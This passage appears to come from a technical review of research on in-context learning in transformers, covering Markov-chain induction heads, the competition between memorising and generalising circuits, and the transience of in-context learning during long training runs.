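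The exact angle is specific to linear regression. The threshold was about 135° for a classification version of the task, and about 60° or 135° for a small nonlinear function, depending on how the researchers sampled the function's parameters. Wide coverage of tasks also doesn't protect against every kind of change. Goddard and colleagues cite earlier studies in which transformers failed when the distribution of inputs x changed, or when the test tasks were at right angles to all training tasks.

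Two theoretical studies also find that in-context learning depends on how the training tasks relate to the test tasks. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, described the difference between training and test tasks as the angle between their subspaces, and derived conditions under which a single linear-attention layer generalises across all such angles. Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, showed that adding training tasks can improve or harm performance, depending on how well the training tasks match the test tasks. Training on more tasks is therefore not always better when the network will face only a narrow range of tasks.

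### Correlated examples within a sequence

The examples within a sequence can also be more or less diverse. In the experiments above, each x was independent of the others, but neighbouring parts of real text tend to be related. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, extended the linear-attention theory to correlated inputs. They asked how much a network can learn about one task from a given number of examples, and did not vary the number of tasks.

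If the inputs in the context are correlated with each other but not with the final query, ℓ examples are worth only

$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell$$

independent ones. Here ρ is the variance of the noise. To calculate k₂, one adds up the squared correlations of each input with every input in the context, including itself, and averages the result over the inputs. Independent inputs give k₂ = 1, so nothing is lost. With k₂ = 2 and ρ = 0.25, 36 examples are worth 20. The formula assumes that correlations fade over a distance much shorter than the context, and it can fail when they extend further.

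However, correlation helps when it includes the query, because examples similar to the query are especially informative about its answer. In experiments by Letey, Lu and colleagues, this correlation reduced the error modestly with linear attention and much more with softmax attention. They suggest that softmax attention can give more weight to the most informative examples for each query, whereas linear attention can use only summary statistics of the whole context.

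## Markov chain experiments: which circuit forms at which task diversity

Markov chain experiments are better suited than regression experiments to finding the circuits a network uses. Regression experiments show whether the network behaves like the memorising or the generalising predictor, but little about the circuits behind that behaviour. In a Markov chain task, the network predicts the next token, as a language model does, and the best generalising solution is a version of the induction head, which researchers can recognise from its attention pattern.

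### Counting what followed the current state

A table of transition probabilities defines a Markov chain, giving the chance of each possible next state for every current state. With three states it could look like this:

| Current state | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Suppose this chain produces A B A B C A B A C B A. A network that doesn't know the table has to predict the next state from the sequence alone. It could count how often each state has occurred. A has occurred five times out of eleven, B four times and C twice, so this method predicts A. It could instead count pairs, to see which states have followed the current state, A. B has followed A three times and C once, so this method predicts B.

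If the experimenters draw each row of the table uniformly from all possible rows, the best estimate from pair counts is

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

where c_ij is the number of times state j has followed state i, N_i is the number of transitions out of i so far, and k is the number of states. In the example, B gets (3 + 1)/(4 + 3), or 57%, C gets 29% and A gets 14%. The 1 in the numerator keeps the estimate from ruling out a transition just because it hasn't happened yet.

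A transformer can count pairs with a statistical induction head, a circuit described in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024). Its previous-token head works as in the ordinary induction circuit, but the later head divides its attention evenly among all the positions that follow an earlier occurrence of the current state, instead of picking out one. In the example, these are positions 2, 4, 7 and 9, which contain B, B, B and C. Averaging their contents gives three quarters B and one quarter C, the same proportions as the counts.

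### From single-state counts to pair counts

Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on sequences 100 states long. Each sequence came from a new Markov chain, usually with two or three possible states, so the networks had no fixed set of chains to memorise. They tracked the networks' progress by comparing the predictions with those of three strategies: guessing uniformly, counting single states, and counting pairs of consecutive states.

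The networks adopted these strategies in that order. The loss dropped quickly to the level of single-state counting, stayed almost flat for a long time, then dropped sharply to near the best possible value. By then, the first layer attended to the previous state, and the second attended to states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state. Ten runs with different random seeds all went through these stages, though the final drop came at different times. One-layer transformers never got past single-state counting, even with eight times as much training.

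When the next state depended on the previous two, networks with three heads per layer went through four stages, from uniform guesses to counts of single states, pairs and finally triples. Networks with only one head per layer did no better than pair counts.

Edelman and colleagues found evidence that single-state counting delays pair counting. They trained networks on two-state chains in which both states were about equally common in the long run. A chain that repeats its current state 90% of the time, whichever state that is, spends half its time in each, so single-state counts give no useful information but pair counts do. Networks trained on such chains learned pair counting much sooner, without a long plateau. This held even when the researchers tested them on the original mix of chains.

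This comparison changes more than one thing, because the current state also predicts the next one better in these chains than in the original mix. This makes pair counts more useful, which could itself speed up learning.

A simplified mathematical model gives a further reason to expect a delay. One set of its weights determines how far back the first layer attends, and another determines which states the second layer treats as matching. Counting pairs requires the first layer to attend one step back and the second to match each state only with itself, while counting single states requires the first layer to attend to the current position and the second to treat all states as matching.

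At the first training step, the second layer moves towards correct matching, as the weights that match a state to itself grow about four times as fast as the others. The first layer is pushed most strongly towards looking at the current position. Its strongest preference shifts to the previous position only at the second training step, once matching has begun. If matching develops slowly, the network stays close to single-state counting in the meantime. The strong initial push towards the current position disappears in chains whose states are equally common.

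The same analysis predicts that the first layer will develop a preference for looking back one step, a weaker one for three steps, and none for two, although only one step is useful. If both states repeat with probability a, the push towards looking back d steps is proportional to the average of λ^(d+1) over the training chains, where λ = 2a − 1. Since λ is negative as often as positive, λ³ (two steps) averages out to zero, while λ² (one step) averages 1/3 and λ⁴ (three steps) averages 1/5. Edelman and colleagues saw such an alternating pattern in real transformers shortly before the final drop in loss.

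### Four strategies for a finite pool of chains

When every sequence comes from a new chain, the network can only generalise. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, instead used a fixed pool of K chains with ten states each, and varied K from 4 to 2,048. The network can then also memorise the chains' transition tables and use the context to work out which chain it is dealing with. Either approach can rely on single states or on pairs, which gives four strategies:

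| | Uses single-state counts | Uses pair counts |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | predicts states in proportion to how often they have occurred | predicts states in proportion to how often they have followed the current one |
| Memorising | identifies the stored chain from how common each state is | identifies the stored chain from its transitions |

The memorising strategies weight each stored chain by how well it fits the sequence. With T_n(i→j) for the transition probabilities of chain n, π_n(i) for how common state i is in that chain in the long run, and equally common chains in the pool, the weights are

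$$\text{single states: } w_n \propto \prod_{j} \pi_n(x_j) \qquad\qquad \text{pairs: } w_n \propto \prod_{j} T_n(x_{j-1}\!\to x_j)$$

The prediction is the weighted average of the stored probabilities for the current state. Counts of consecutive pairs usually identify the chain much faster than counts of single states. For example, one two-state chain might repeat its state 90% of the time and another only 10%. Both spend half their time in each state, so single-state counts can never distinguish them. After the same state appears four times in a row, which is three repeats, the pair formula favours the first chain by 0.9³ to 0.1³, or 729 to 1.

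Park and colleagues used two tests to identify a two-layer transformer's strategy. First, they shuffled the context, which keeps the count of each state but destroys the pairs of consecutive states, so it harms only a network that relies on pairs. Second, they gave the network a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the chains in the training pool than to an equal number of freshly generated chains. A generalising network's predictions should be about equally close to both sets.

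### How pool size, training time and model size change the strategy

The networks memorised the chains when trained on few of them and generalised when trained on many. After 839 training steps, the error on new chains was much lower with 64 training chains than with fewer, and above 64 it was almost the same as the error on training chains.

Near this boundary, the network's strategy also changed during training. With 128 chains, an induction head appeared after about 600 steps, and the error fell on both training chains and new ones. With further training, the network moved from generalising to memorising, so the error rose again on new chains but stayed low on the training chains.

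To describe such transitions, Park and colleagues fitted a weighted mixture of the four strategies to each network's predictions on training chains. With 64 chains, the mixture shifted from single-state counting to pair counting, then slowly to memorising with pairs. The weights, though fitted only to training chains, also predicted how the error on new chains would rise and fall. This suggests that the loss of generalisation comes from a change of strategy rather than an overall decline in performance.

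When the researchers widened the network by making its vectors four times as long, it needed about 1,024 chains instead of 64 for pair-count generalisation. They attribute the change to faster memorising, because there is no obvious reason why extra width would make pair counting harder.

The number of states also matters. With two states, the networks almost never settled on pair-count generalisation, even with 2,048 chains. The table for a two-state chain is easier to store because it takes only two numbers to define, compared with 90 for a ten-state chain. A large pool also contains a close match for almost any new two-state chain, so memorising works well even on chains outside the pool. Edelman and colleagues' networks did learn pair counting with two states, but they never saw the same chain twice.

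Changing the input format can also remove a strategy. In another experiment, each token contained both the current state and the transition that led to it. Identifying a chain from pairs was then no harder than identifying it from single states, and the network stopped memorising with single states. Changing how the network encodes positions greatly delayed both strategies based on pairs, and the network with 128 chains memorised using single states for a long time.

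### Tracing the generalising and memorising circuits

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy traced a circuit for each strategy, because a good fit to four formulas doesn't show what happens inside the network. Their main network had two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP, and was trained on ten-state chains in sequences of up to 256 states. It went through the same four strategies as Park and colleagues' networks.

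The researchers treated the network as a graph in which each connection carries the output of one part to another. They replaced the output on one connection at a time with its average over many sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They took the connections that mattered as a provisional circuit, then cut all the others at once and checked how well the circuit worked alone.

| Strategy | First attention layer | Second attention layer | Source of the predicted probabilities |
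|---|---|---|---|
| Generalising, single states | averages all states | not needed | context |
| Memorising, single states | averages all states | minor role | weights of the MLPs |
| Generalising, pairs | attends to the previous state | attends to states that followed the current one before | context |
| Memorising, pairs | attends to the previous state | averages over the whole sequence | weights of the second MLP |

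The generalising circuit for pairs is a statistical induction head. In the trained network, most of its information passes through the first MLP, which the textbook circuit doesn't need.

The memorising circuit for pairs has a different structure, with three steps that Gibson and colleagues call encoding, pooling and decoding. The first attention layer and the first MLP turn each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence, and the second MLP uses the average together with the current state s_n to produce the prediction:

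$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \text{prediction} = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

The average φ is a task vector that summarizes which chain produced the sequence. The second MLP computes the function ψ, which uses this vector to retrieve that chain's stored transition probabilities.

The first MLP is essential because a sum of vectors for the two states would lose information about pairs. The sequences A B A B A B and A A A B B B contain the same states equally often, so an average of such sums would be nearly the same for both. The MLP can give the pair "A then B" its own vector, so the average depends on how often that pair occurs.

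To test whether φ determines which chain the network uses, the researchers saved φ while the network read a sequence from one chain, then inserted it while the network read a sequence from another. The network then predicted the next state from the second sequence's current state, using the first chain's transition probabilities. This is strong evidence that the identity of the chain and the current state reach the decoder separately.

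Other measurements agree with this account. During training, task vectors from the same chain formed increasingly distinct clusters, and the information they contained about the chain's identity approached the maximum. A linear readout recovered the chain's identity better than it recovered the pair counts. The task vector therefore seems to store the chain's identity rather than the pair counts used to infer it.

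The full circuit is less certain for larger pools. With 64 and 128 chains, the traced circuit worked poorly alone, and recovering performance required restoring many more connections. Inserting task vectors still had the same effect in these networks, so the task vector is better established than the exact connections around it.

### Two weak biases that lead to the induction head

Gibson and colleagues studied why networks reliably leave the long plateau at single-state counting in the right direction. They used a simplified transformer without MLPs, trained on a new chain for every sequence. Two of its parameters account for the final drop in loss: δ, how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and β, the strength of matching in the second layer. These correspond to two of the strengths in Reddy's nested formula for image-label tasks.

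At first, both layers attend evenly to the whole sequence. A rough calculation suggests that this is a saddle point like the one in Reddy's analysis, from which the network could also move away from the induction head. A more careful calculation finds that each parameter gets a small push of its own in the right direction:

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N}$$

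N is the sequence length, and H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is close to log N. I and F₁ are positive numbers that depend on the distribution of training chains.

The push on δ comes from a slight tendency to return to the same state after two steps. In some chains a state tends to repeat, which raises the average chance of a return. With ten states, the average probability of returning after two steps is 10.8%, compared with 10% if the two states were unrelated. The state just before the current one is therefore a slightly better guess for the next state than a random earlier one, so attending to it reduces the loss a little.

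The push on β comes from the same kind of weak signal that lets matching start early in Muşat and colleagues' networks. If B often follows A, an equal-weight average of the states leading up to each B contains slightly more As than usual, so the second layer can start to match A with positions that contain B. At position i, the relevant earlier state makes up only 1/i of the average. Summing these 1/i terms over the whole sequence gives H_N.

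Once β and δ are large enough to reinforce each other, the loss drops sharply, as in Reddy's network. To check the role of the two biases, the researchers replaced the second-to-last state of each sequence with a random draw that removed the two-step tendency. As predicted, β still grew linearly with training time, but δ now grew with the square of training time instead of linearly, because its growth depended on β.

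In the simplified network, the part that counts single states using the first layer gives δ its main push, although the final circuit doesn't use that part. Single-state counting may therefore slow learning, as Edelman and colleagues argue, while some of the same mechanism helps move the network toward the final circuit.

### Waiting time and sequence length

Since β grows faster than δ, it largely determines how long the plateau lasts. For a network that makes one prediction at the end of each sequence, the waiting time grows like

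$$\tau \sim \frac{N}{\log N}$$

Increasing the number of states, N, from 256 to 1,024 makes the waiting time about 3.2 times as long. If the network predicts at every position, the waiting time grows like 2N/(log N)², so the same increase makes it about 2.6 times as long.

This growth is much slower than in associative recall, where the number of updates grew with roughly the square of the number of pairs. A likely reason is that a longer Markov sequence adds more examples of the transitions the network needs, along with more distractors. In a ten-state chain, the current state makes up about a tenth of the sequence on average, however long the sequence is.

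The formula held in the simplified network and in more ordinary two-layer networks trained with gradient descent. But with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser with weight decay, and a prediction at every position, the waiting time hardly changed with sequence length. AdamW rescales gradients, which can offset their shrinking. The formula also failed with rotary position encoding, a common method that represents positions by rotating queries and keys. The main network used both AdamW and rotary encoding, so the theory is more convincing as an explanation of why the drop happens than as a prediction of when it happens in standard transformers.

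### The lower threshold: a race between circuits

When networks train on a finite pool of Markov chains, memorising the chains competes with forming an induction head. Gibson and colleagues found a threshold, K₁*, of about 94 chains. Networks trained on fewer chains went from single-state counting to memorising without ever forming an induction head. Those trained on more did form one, at about the same point in training regardless of pool size.

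The boundary was sharp. The researchers trained 64 networks on the same pool of 94 chains with different random seeds. Some formed an induction head early, while others still had none after 50,000 steps. Nguyen and Reddy had seen a similar split near the tipping point in their classification task.

The explanation is also similar. Suppose that the network's prediction is a mixture of the outputs of two circuits, a and b:

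$$\hat\pi = \vartheta\,\hat\pi_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b$$

Training shifts the weight ϑ towards whichever circuit currently gives the correct next state a higher probability. It also scales each circuit's gradient by that circuit's share of the mixture, so a small early lead can decide the outcome. A larger pool slows only memorising, which favours the induction head.

To test this, the researchers changed the speed of each circuit separately:

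| Change | Circuit affected | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the gradient for previous-state attention to a tenth | induction head forms more slowly | about twice as high |
| Tell the second MLP which chain produced the sequence | memorising develops faster | about ten times as high |

Both changes favour memorising, so they raise the number of chains needed for the induction head to prevail. In separate checks, each change had little effect on how fast the other circuit formed.

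Slowing the induction head gives cleaner evidence than telling the network which chain it is reading. Slowing the head does not change the network's size or its output for any given weights, so the higher threshold cannot come from a change in what the network can store. Telling the network which chain it is reading makes memorising easier as well as faster, because the network no longer has to identify the chain from the context. Some of the tenfold increase may therefore come from the easier task and not from speed alone.

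The competition between memorisation and the induction head also supports Park and colleagues' explanation for wider networks. If a wider network memorises faster, the pool of chains must be larger for the induction head to form first.

### The upper threshold: what the memorising circuit can store

An induction head can form first and still fade. With pools somewhat above 94 chains, networks generalised to new chains at first, then memorised the training chains and lost that ability. A memorising network predicts its training chains better because identifying a known chain takes less context than estimating an unknown one. With a pool of 128 chains, the ideal memorising predictor for pairs is close to its best performance after about 100 states, while the generalising predictor needs about 10,000 to do comparably well.

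For larger pools, the generalising stage lasted longer. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from the appearance of the induction head until the training loss fell below that of the ideal pair-counting predictor, which is impossible without some memorising. This time grew approximately as

$$\Delta\tau_K \propto (K_2^{*} - K)^{-2}, \qquad K_2^{*} \approx 7{,}000$$

As K approaches K₂*, the time grows without limit. The researchers therefore expect networks trained on more than about 7,000 chains to keep the induction head indefinitely.

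They also estimated K₂* from the share of chains that the network eventually memorises. Beyond about 256 chains, it could memorise only some of them, and the share fell steadily as the pool grew. Extending this trend to zero gives a threshold of about 5,000 chains. Both estimates are extrapolations. A network that still generalises when training stops might memorise later, so no finite run can confirm that the upper threshold exists.

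Limited storage is the most likely reason for this limit. To find out which part of the memorising circuit sets it, the researchers built a small model with only the encoding, pooling and decoding steps, and measured the largest number of chains at which it still beat the ideal pair-counting predictor. A deeper encoder made almost no difference. Adding a second hidden layer to the decoder raised the limit from about a hundred chains to between a thousand and ten thousand, and longer task vectors also raised it steeply. The limit therefore seems to come from retrieving the right transition table rather than from recognising the chain. However, the small model is too simple to form an induction head, and its decoder differs from the one in the full transformer, so its results are better evidence of which factors affect the limit than of the limit's exact value.

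The two thresholds help reconcile the race and capacity explanations from other tasks. Nguyen and Reddy's threshold resembles K₁*, because it separates networks that learn in context from those that memorise first. The regression threshold of Raventós and colleagues looks more like K₂*, because it separates networks that later turned to memorising from those that never did. This is only an analogy, because nobody has traced the corresponding circuits in the regression networks.

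### Generalising without an induction head

The encoding, pooling and decoding circuit can generalise as well as memorise. A ten-state chain has 10 × 10 = 100 possible transitions, so a task vector with about 100 numbers can store the frequency of every pair. When Gibson and colleagues trained their small model with a task vector of that size on a very large pool of chains, it came close to the ideal pair-counting predictor on new chains. When the pool was small, the model memorised the chains, even though its task vector could have stored the frequencies.

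Full transformers can do the same. The researchers forced the second attention layer to attend evenly to the whole sequence, which prevents it from acting as an induction head. The network still showed all four strategies, including pair-count generalisation, once its vectors were about 100 numbers long. Ordinary two-layer transformers form an induction head for this task, but a network with long enough vectors and a diverse enough training pool can learn to generalise without one.

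## When in-context learning fades with longer training

In the regression and Markov chain experiments, some networks first generalised and later memorised the training tasks, which lowered their loss. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that ICL can fade even when copying from the context already solves every training sequence. They used the term "transience" for ICL that emerges and then disappears while the training loss keeps falling.

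### Training a hundred times longer

Singh and colleagues used Chan and colleagues' Omniglot task and 12-layer transformer, with 1,600 characters and 20 drawings of each. Unlike in most of Chan and colleagues' experiments, every training sequence was bursty, so the model could solve the whole task by copying labels from the context.

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning (ICL) peaked on such data. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps. In both of their runs, ICL accuracy rose to a peak and then slowly declined. The loss kept falling and accuracy on training sequences was 100%, so it was impossible to tell from either measure that the network was changing its strategy.

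The network was trained for 50 million steps of 32 sequences each, or 1.6 billion sequences out of more than 10²⁷ possible ones. Sequences almost never repeated, so the network could not have memorised them whole. But it could have memorised the label of each drawing, because there were only 32,000 drawings and each appeared about 450,000 times with the same label.

Accuracy on the in-weights learning (IWL) test rose very slowly while in-context learning declined. The test leaves the correct label out of the context, whereas training always includes it. In shorter runs with a fixed image encoder, Singh and colleagues added the correct label to the test's context, but next to the wrong character. Accuracy then started to rise sooner. The network was therefore learning associations that the standard test barely detected, and it still made some use of the labels in the context.

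The standard ICL test can also miss the start of the decline. It relabels two characters as 0 and 1, so the labels the network stored for them in training are not among the possible answers. In a stricter test, the researchers swapped the labels of two training characters in the context, so the network had to choose between the context and its stored labels. With 12,800 classes, accuracy on this test rose above 50% and then fell, while the standard test still showed no decline. With 1,600 classes, accuracy on the stricter test never reached 50%.

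### What changes the peak and the decline

Singh and colleagues varied the network and the data to see how high ICL accuracy rose and how fast it fell afterwards:

| Change | Peak of ICL accuracy | Decline after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Greater depth | no consistent trend | similar |
| Longer vectors (a wider network) | higher | slower |
| From 10 to 15 and 20 drawings per class | higher | faster |
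| From 20 to 160 drawings per class | lower | faster |
| From 1,600 to 12,800 classes | higher | slower |
| Zipf exponent of 1 instead of 0 | much later | slow |
| Zipf exponent of 2 | no ICL | none to observe |

Making the network deeper did not make ICL last longer, and ICL peaked lower in an 18-layer network than in the 12-layer one. Making the network wider did help ICL last, which could mean either that wider networks are better at ICL or that ICL and IWL interfere less in them. To find out which, the researchers trained some networks on data that required ICL and others on data that required IWL. Width consistently improved IWL but not ICL, so they favour the second explanation.

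Singh and colleagues found that ICL peaked higher and faded more slowly when the dataset had more classes rather than more drawings per class. They compared 12,800 classes of 20 drawings with 1,600 classes of 160, so both datasets contained 256,000 labelled images, including rotated and mirrored ones. One likely reason is that each class appears only an eighth as often in the dataset with more classes, so the network has fewer chances to memorise its label. These results also limit Chan and colleagues' finding that within-class variation promotes ICL. Some variation raises the peak but doesn't make ICL last, and too much lowers the peak.

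Moderate skew in the class frequencies delayed both the rise and the decline of ICL. At α = 1, the network also had more IWL than at α = 0, as expected from Chan and colleagues' finding that the two strategies can coexist at this exponent. In the longer runs, however, this coexistence appears to be a temporary stage that researchers can preserve by stopping training at the right time. At α = 2, the network memorised the common classes and never acquired ICL.

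None of these changes in the data made ICL permanent, though many classes or moderate skew delayed its disappearance until later in training.

### Regularisation

Transience is in some ways the opposite of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later finds a general solution. Penalties on large weights can encourage grokking, so Singh and colleagues tested whether they also preserve ICL. They used L2 regularisation, which adds the squared weights to the loss:

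$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2$$

As the weight penalty λ increased, in-context learning (ICL) declined more slowly, then stopped declining within the training period. In-weights learning (IWL) faded instead. This suggests that the ICL solution needs smaller weights than the IWL solution, so the penalty favours ICL. When λ exceeded 0.0001, ICL became transient again and the network never learned IWL.

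Regularisation is therefore the only change they found that may prevent the loss of in-context learning rather than postpone it, though no finite training run can prove that the ability would last forever. Its drawback is that the networks that kept in-context learning had little or no in-weights learning. That would be a serious defect in a language model, which needs to store facts in its weights as well as use its context.

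The researchers also applied weight decay, a closely related penalty, to one part of the network at a time. ICL still faded when they penalised only the attention layers, but it lasted better when they penalised only the MLPs or only the image encoder. Earlier studies had found that MLPs store much of what a transformer memorises. The result therefore fits the idea that IWL competes with ICL and makes it fade, and that penalising the parts that memorise gives ICL an advantage.

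### Items from a language model's vocabulary

To test whether transience depends on images, Singh and colleagues replaced the drawings with token embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent tokens. They took embeddings from four sizes of Meta's LLaMA 1 and grouped similar ones into 3,200 classes of five. One class contained "Britain", "England", "Madrid", "Spanish" and "Espagne". Other classes were less coherent, such as one that included "hover", "gz" and "RGB".

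Two groupings for each of the four models gave eight datasets, and ICL was transient on all of them. It peaked lower than on Omniglot and rose and fell sooner, which makes sense because the datasets had only 16,000 item-label pairs, half as many as the Omniglot dataset. ICL was also more sensitive to the starting weights, and in some runs it never emerged.

This shows that transience isn't specific to handwritten characters, but it is weak evidence about language, because the network still received lists of items and labels, without grammar or the other structure of text.

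### Transience in small networks

Reddy did not see in-context learning fade in the two-layer network described earlier, and suggested that the much larger network used by Singh and colleagues may have slowly memorised a finite set of training items. That larger network saw the same 32,000 drawings repeatedly, whereas Reddy's items contained fresh noise every time.

Later experiments show that transience doesn't require a large network. Nguyen and Reddy observed it in a one-layer transformer. So did Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, whose network had one attention head followed by an MLP. In their task, five reference points divide a sphere into five regions, and every other point belongs to the class of the nearest reference point. The context contains 30 labelled points but not the reference points themselves, and the network has to classify another point. During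 training, the sequences used only m different sets of reference points:

| Sets of reference points, m | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| 2 | memorised almost immediately |
| 4, 8 or 16 | ICL appeared, then faded |
| 512 or 2,048 | ICL was more persistent |

With m = 16, accuracy on new sets of reference points peaked and then fell, while accuracy on the training sets kept improving. At the peak, the attention weights resembled a solution that gives more weight to the labels of nearby context points, but they no longer resembled it by the end of training.

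These results don't fully settle the disagreement between Reddy and Singh and colleagues. Thirty labelled points show the boundaries between regions only approximately, so Dragutinović and colleagues' network could lower its loss by memorising the exact boundaries. In Reddy's task, copying left almost no loss to reduce. Whether ICL fades may therefore depend less on the network's size than on how much loss remains once the network can copy.

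### In-context learning on unseen tokens

The tests so far use either familiar items with new labels or new items that resemble the training items. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) replaced a token's embedding with a random vector to test whether a model can use its context when the embedding contains no learned information. They call this ability structural ICL, and they call ICL with ordinary tokens conditional ICL. People show the structural kind when they can tell from its position that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug", without having seen the word before.

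They first studied the MultiBERTs, a set of language models with public checkpoints that were trained to fill in missing words. At each checkpoint, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell nouns from adjectives using the model's internal vectors. They then applied the probe to sentences of the form "The dog is happy". When they replaced the noun and the adjective with random vectors, the probe's accuracy rose sharply early in the model's training, then fell to chance.

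For ordinary words, the models came to rely on stored information. Early in training, a probe on the seventh layer, where the vectors contain information from the rest of the sentence, did better than a probe on the embeddings. This advantage later shrank almost to nothing, sooner for common words than for rare ones. In sentences such as "The happy is dog", the models increasingly represented "happy" as an adjective even though it was in the noun's position. Some of this change is harmless, because a model that has learned the word "dog" can identify it as a noun without using the rest of the sentence.

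Anand and colleagues saw the same loss of in-context learning (ICL) in a small model trained on an artificial language with 10,000 words. The model read a short sentence and a query word, then had to produce a pattern that depended on whether the query was a noun or an adjective. For "dog is happy" and the query "dog", the answer was "happy dog dog". One word in ten could be either a noun or an adjective, which put mild pressure on the model to use the sentence. Without such words, ICL did not emerge.

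Structural ICL appeared early and then vanished at every level of skew tested. Conditional ICL usually survived to some degree, especially for rare words. With a Zipf exponent of 1.5, however, the model eventually lost both. It memorised the common words and failed completely on the rarest ones, which it had seen too seldom to learn. Overall accuracy remained high because those words rarely appeared.

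A change in the embeddings may partly explain this. In the artificial language, structural ICL disappeared when the embeddings of nouns and adjectives began to separate into groups. After that, a random vector no longer resembles the inputs that later layers normally receive, so the model may still contain a rule for using the context but be unable to apply it to that vector.

### Forgetting the embeddings on purpose

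If structural ICL disappears because the model comes to rely on its embeddings, erasing them regularly should preserve it. Anand and colleagues tested this with active forgetting, a method others had developed to help language models adapt to new languages. Every 1,000 steps, they replaced all the embeddings with new random ones and left the rest of the model unchanged. Accuracy on unseen tokens was then nearly perfect at every level of skew. But the model could no longer store anything useful in its embeddings, so it lost its preference for IWL even on common words.

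They therefore stopped the resets after a certain number of steps and then let the embeddings train normally. With this temporary forgetting, the model memorised common words and used the context for rare and unseen ones. This worked for all the skewed distributions they tested, not just those near α = 1. But if the resets stop too early, structural ICL doesn't always persist, and if they continue for very long, the model behaves as it does under active forgetting. The researchers searched for suitable settings in each case.

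Increasing the weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 barely improved the model's performance on unseen tokens. So although this kind of regularisation preserved ICL in Singh and colleagues' experiments, it doesn't protect ICL on tokens the model has never learned.

The results also held for a version of Chan and colleagues' task that used learned embeddings instead of images. Structural ICL disappeared while conditional ICL persisted. Temporary forgetting preserved structural ICL, along with about 90% of the usual IWL on common tokens. The persistence of conditional ICL differs from Singh and colleagues' result, but these networks were smaller, and tokens sometimes appeared with labels other than their usual ones, which makes memorising less reliable.

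Structural ICL also fades in an ordinary language model. Anand and colleagues tested checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B on syllogisms of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", and checked whether the model assigned Z a higher probability than Y. Accuracy climbed to nearly 100% when the terms were letters of the alphabet. When an unseen token replaced X, accuracy rose early in training and later fell below chance, even though the argument doesn't depend on what X means.

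Fine-tuning can restore the ability. The researchers trained GPT-2 large, the largest version they used, on Wikipedia sentences for 2,000 steps. At each step they replaced about 10% of the tokens with random vectors, then restored the original embeddings. Accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen token rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy with ordinary letters hardly changed (93.3% before and 92.3% after). Fine-tuning on the same text without random vectors left accuracy on unseen tokens well below chance. The effect is large for so little training, although the researchers tested it on only one simple kind of argument.

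### Evidence from language-model pretraining

Unseen tokens are a special case, and it matters more whether language models lose ordinary ICL. Singh and colleagues raised this possibility because developers often train small models, which are cheaper to run, on far more text than would be efficient for training alone. They also gave reasons why nobody had observed such a loss. Language has a large vocabulary and skewed word frequencies, which both postponed transience in their experiments, and developers train many language models with weight decay.

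ICL can keep improving even when induction heads weaken, as they do in some language models. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through eight checkpoints each. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their average induction score then levelled off or fell slightly. Function-vector heads, which encode the task shown in the prompt, appeared at around step 16,000 and grew stronger until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when the induction heads appeared and kept improving throughout training.

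Many of the heads that became strong function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction is a simple early mechanism that helps the model develop a more effective one. Alternatively, a function-vector head might combine induction with other mechanisms, so that its induction score falls because its attention serves more purposes. But function-vector heads with low induction scores also matter for few-shot accuracy, which is hard to explain if these heads depend on induction.

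Yin and Steinhardt proposed suppressing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. Sahin and colleagues' HAPAX experiments come close to this test, and function-vector heads still formed in them. Induction heads may often turn into function-vector heads, but function-vector heads seem able to form without many strong induction heads.

A language model can also get temporarily worse at using its context. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes such a dip in Pythia 160M, which was tested on completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to". The correct answer is Anna, so a model that repeats the most frequent name gets it wrong. Accuracy fell below chance early in training and recovered by about step 5,000. Meanwhile, the loss on ordinary text fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.80 at step 5,000.

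Worse language modelling therefore does not explain the dip in *Copying Before Suppression*. The dip also does not count as transience, because the ability came back.

Much longer training hasn't produced a clear lasting loss either. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports that OLMo-2-7B, an open model, ranked the correct answer first on 53% of in-context prompts at the end of its first training stage, after 3.9 trillion tokens. This rose to 64% after another 5 billion tokens in the second stage, and to 69% in the released model, which averages the weights of three second-stage runs. The second stage used a different mixture of data, so the gain may come from the new data rather than longer training. Still, a model that had permanently lost ICL during the first stage would be unlikely to recover so quickly.

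### Sudden losses and recoveries

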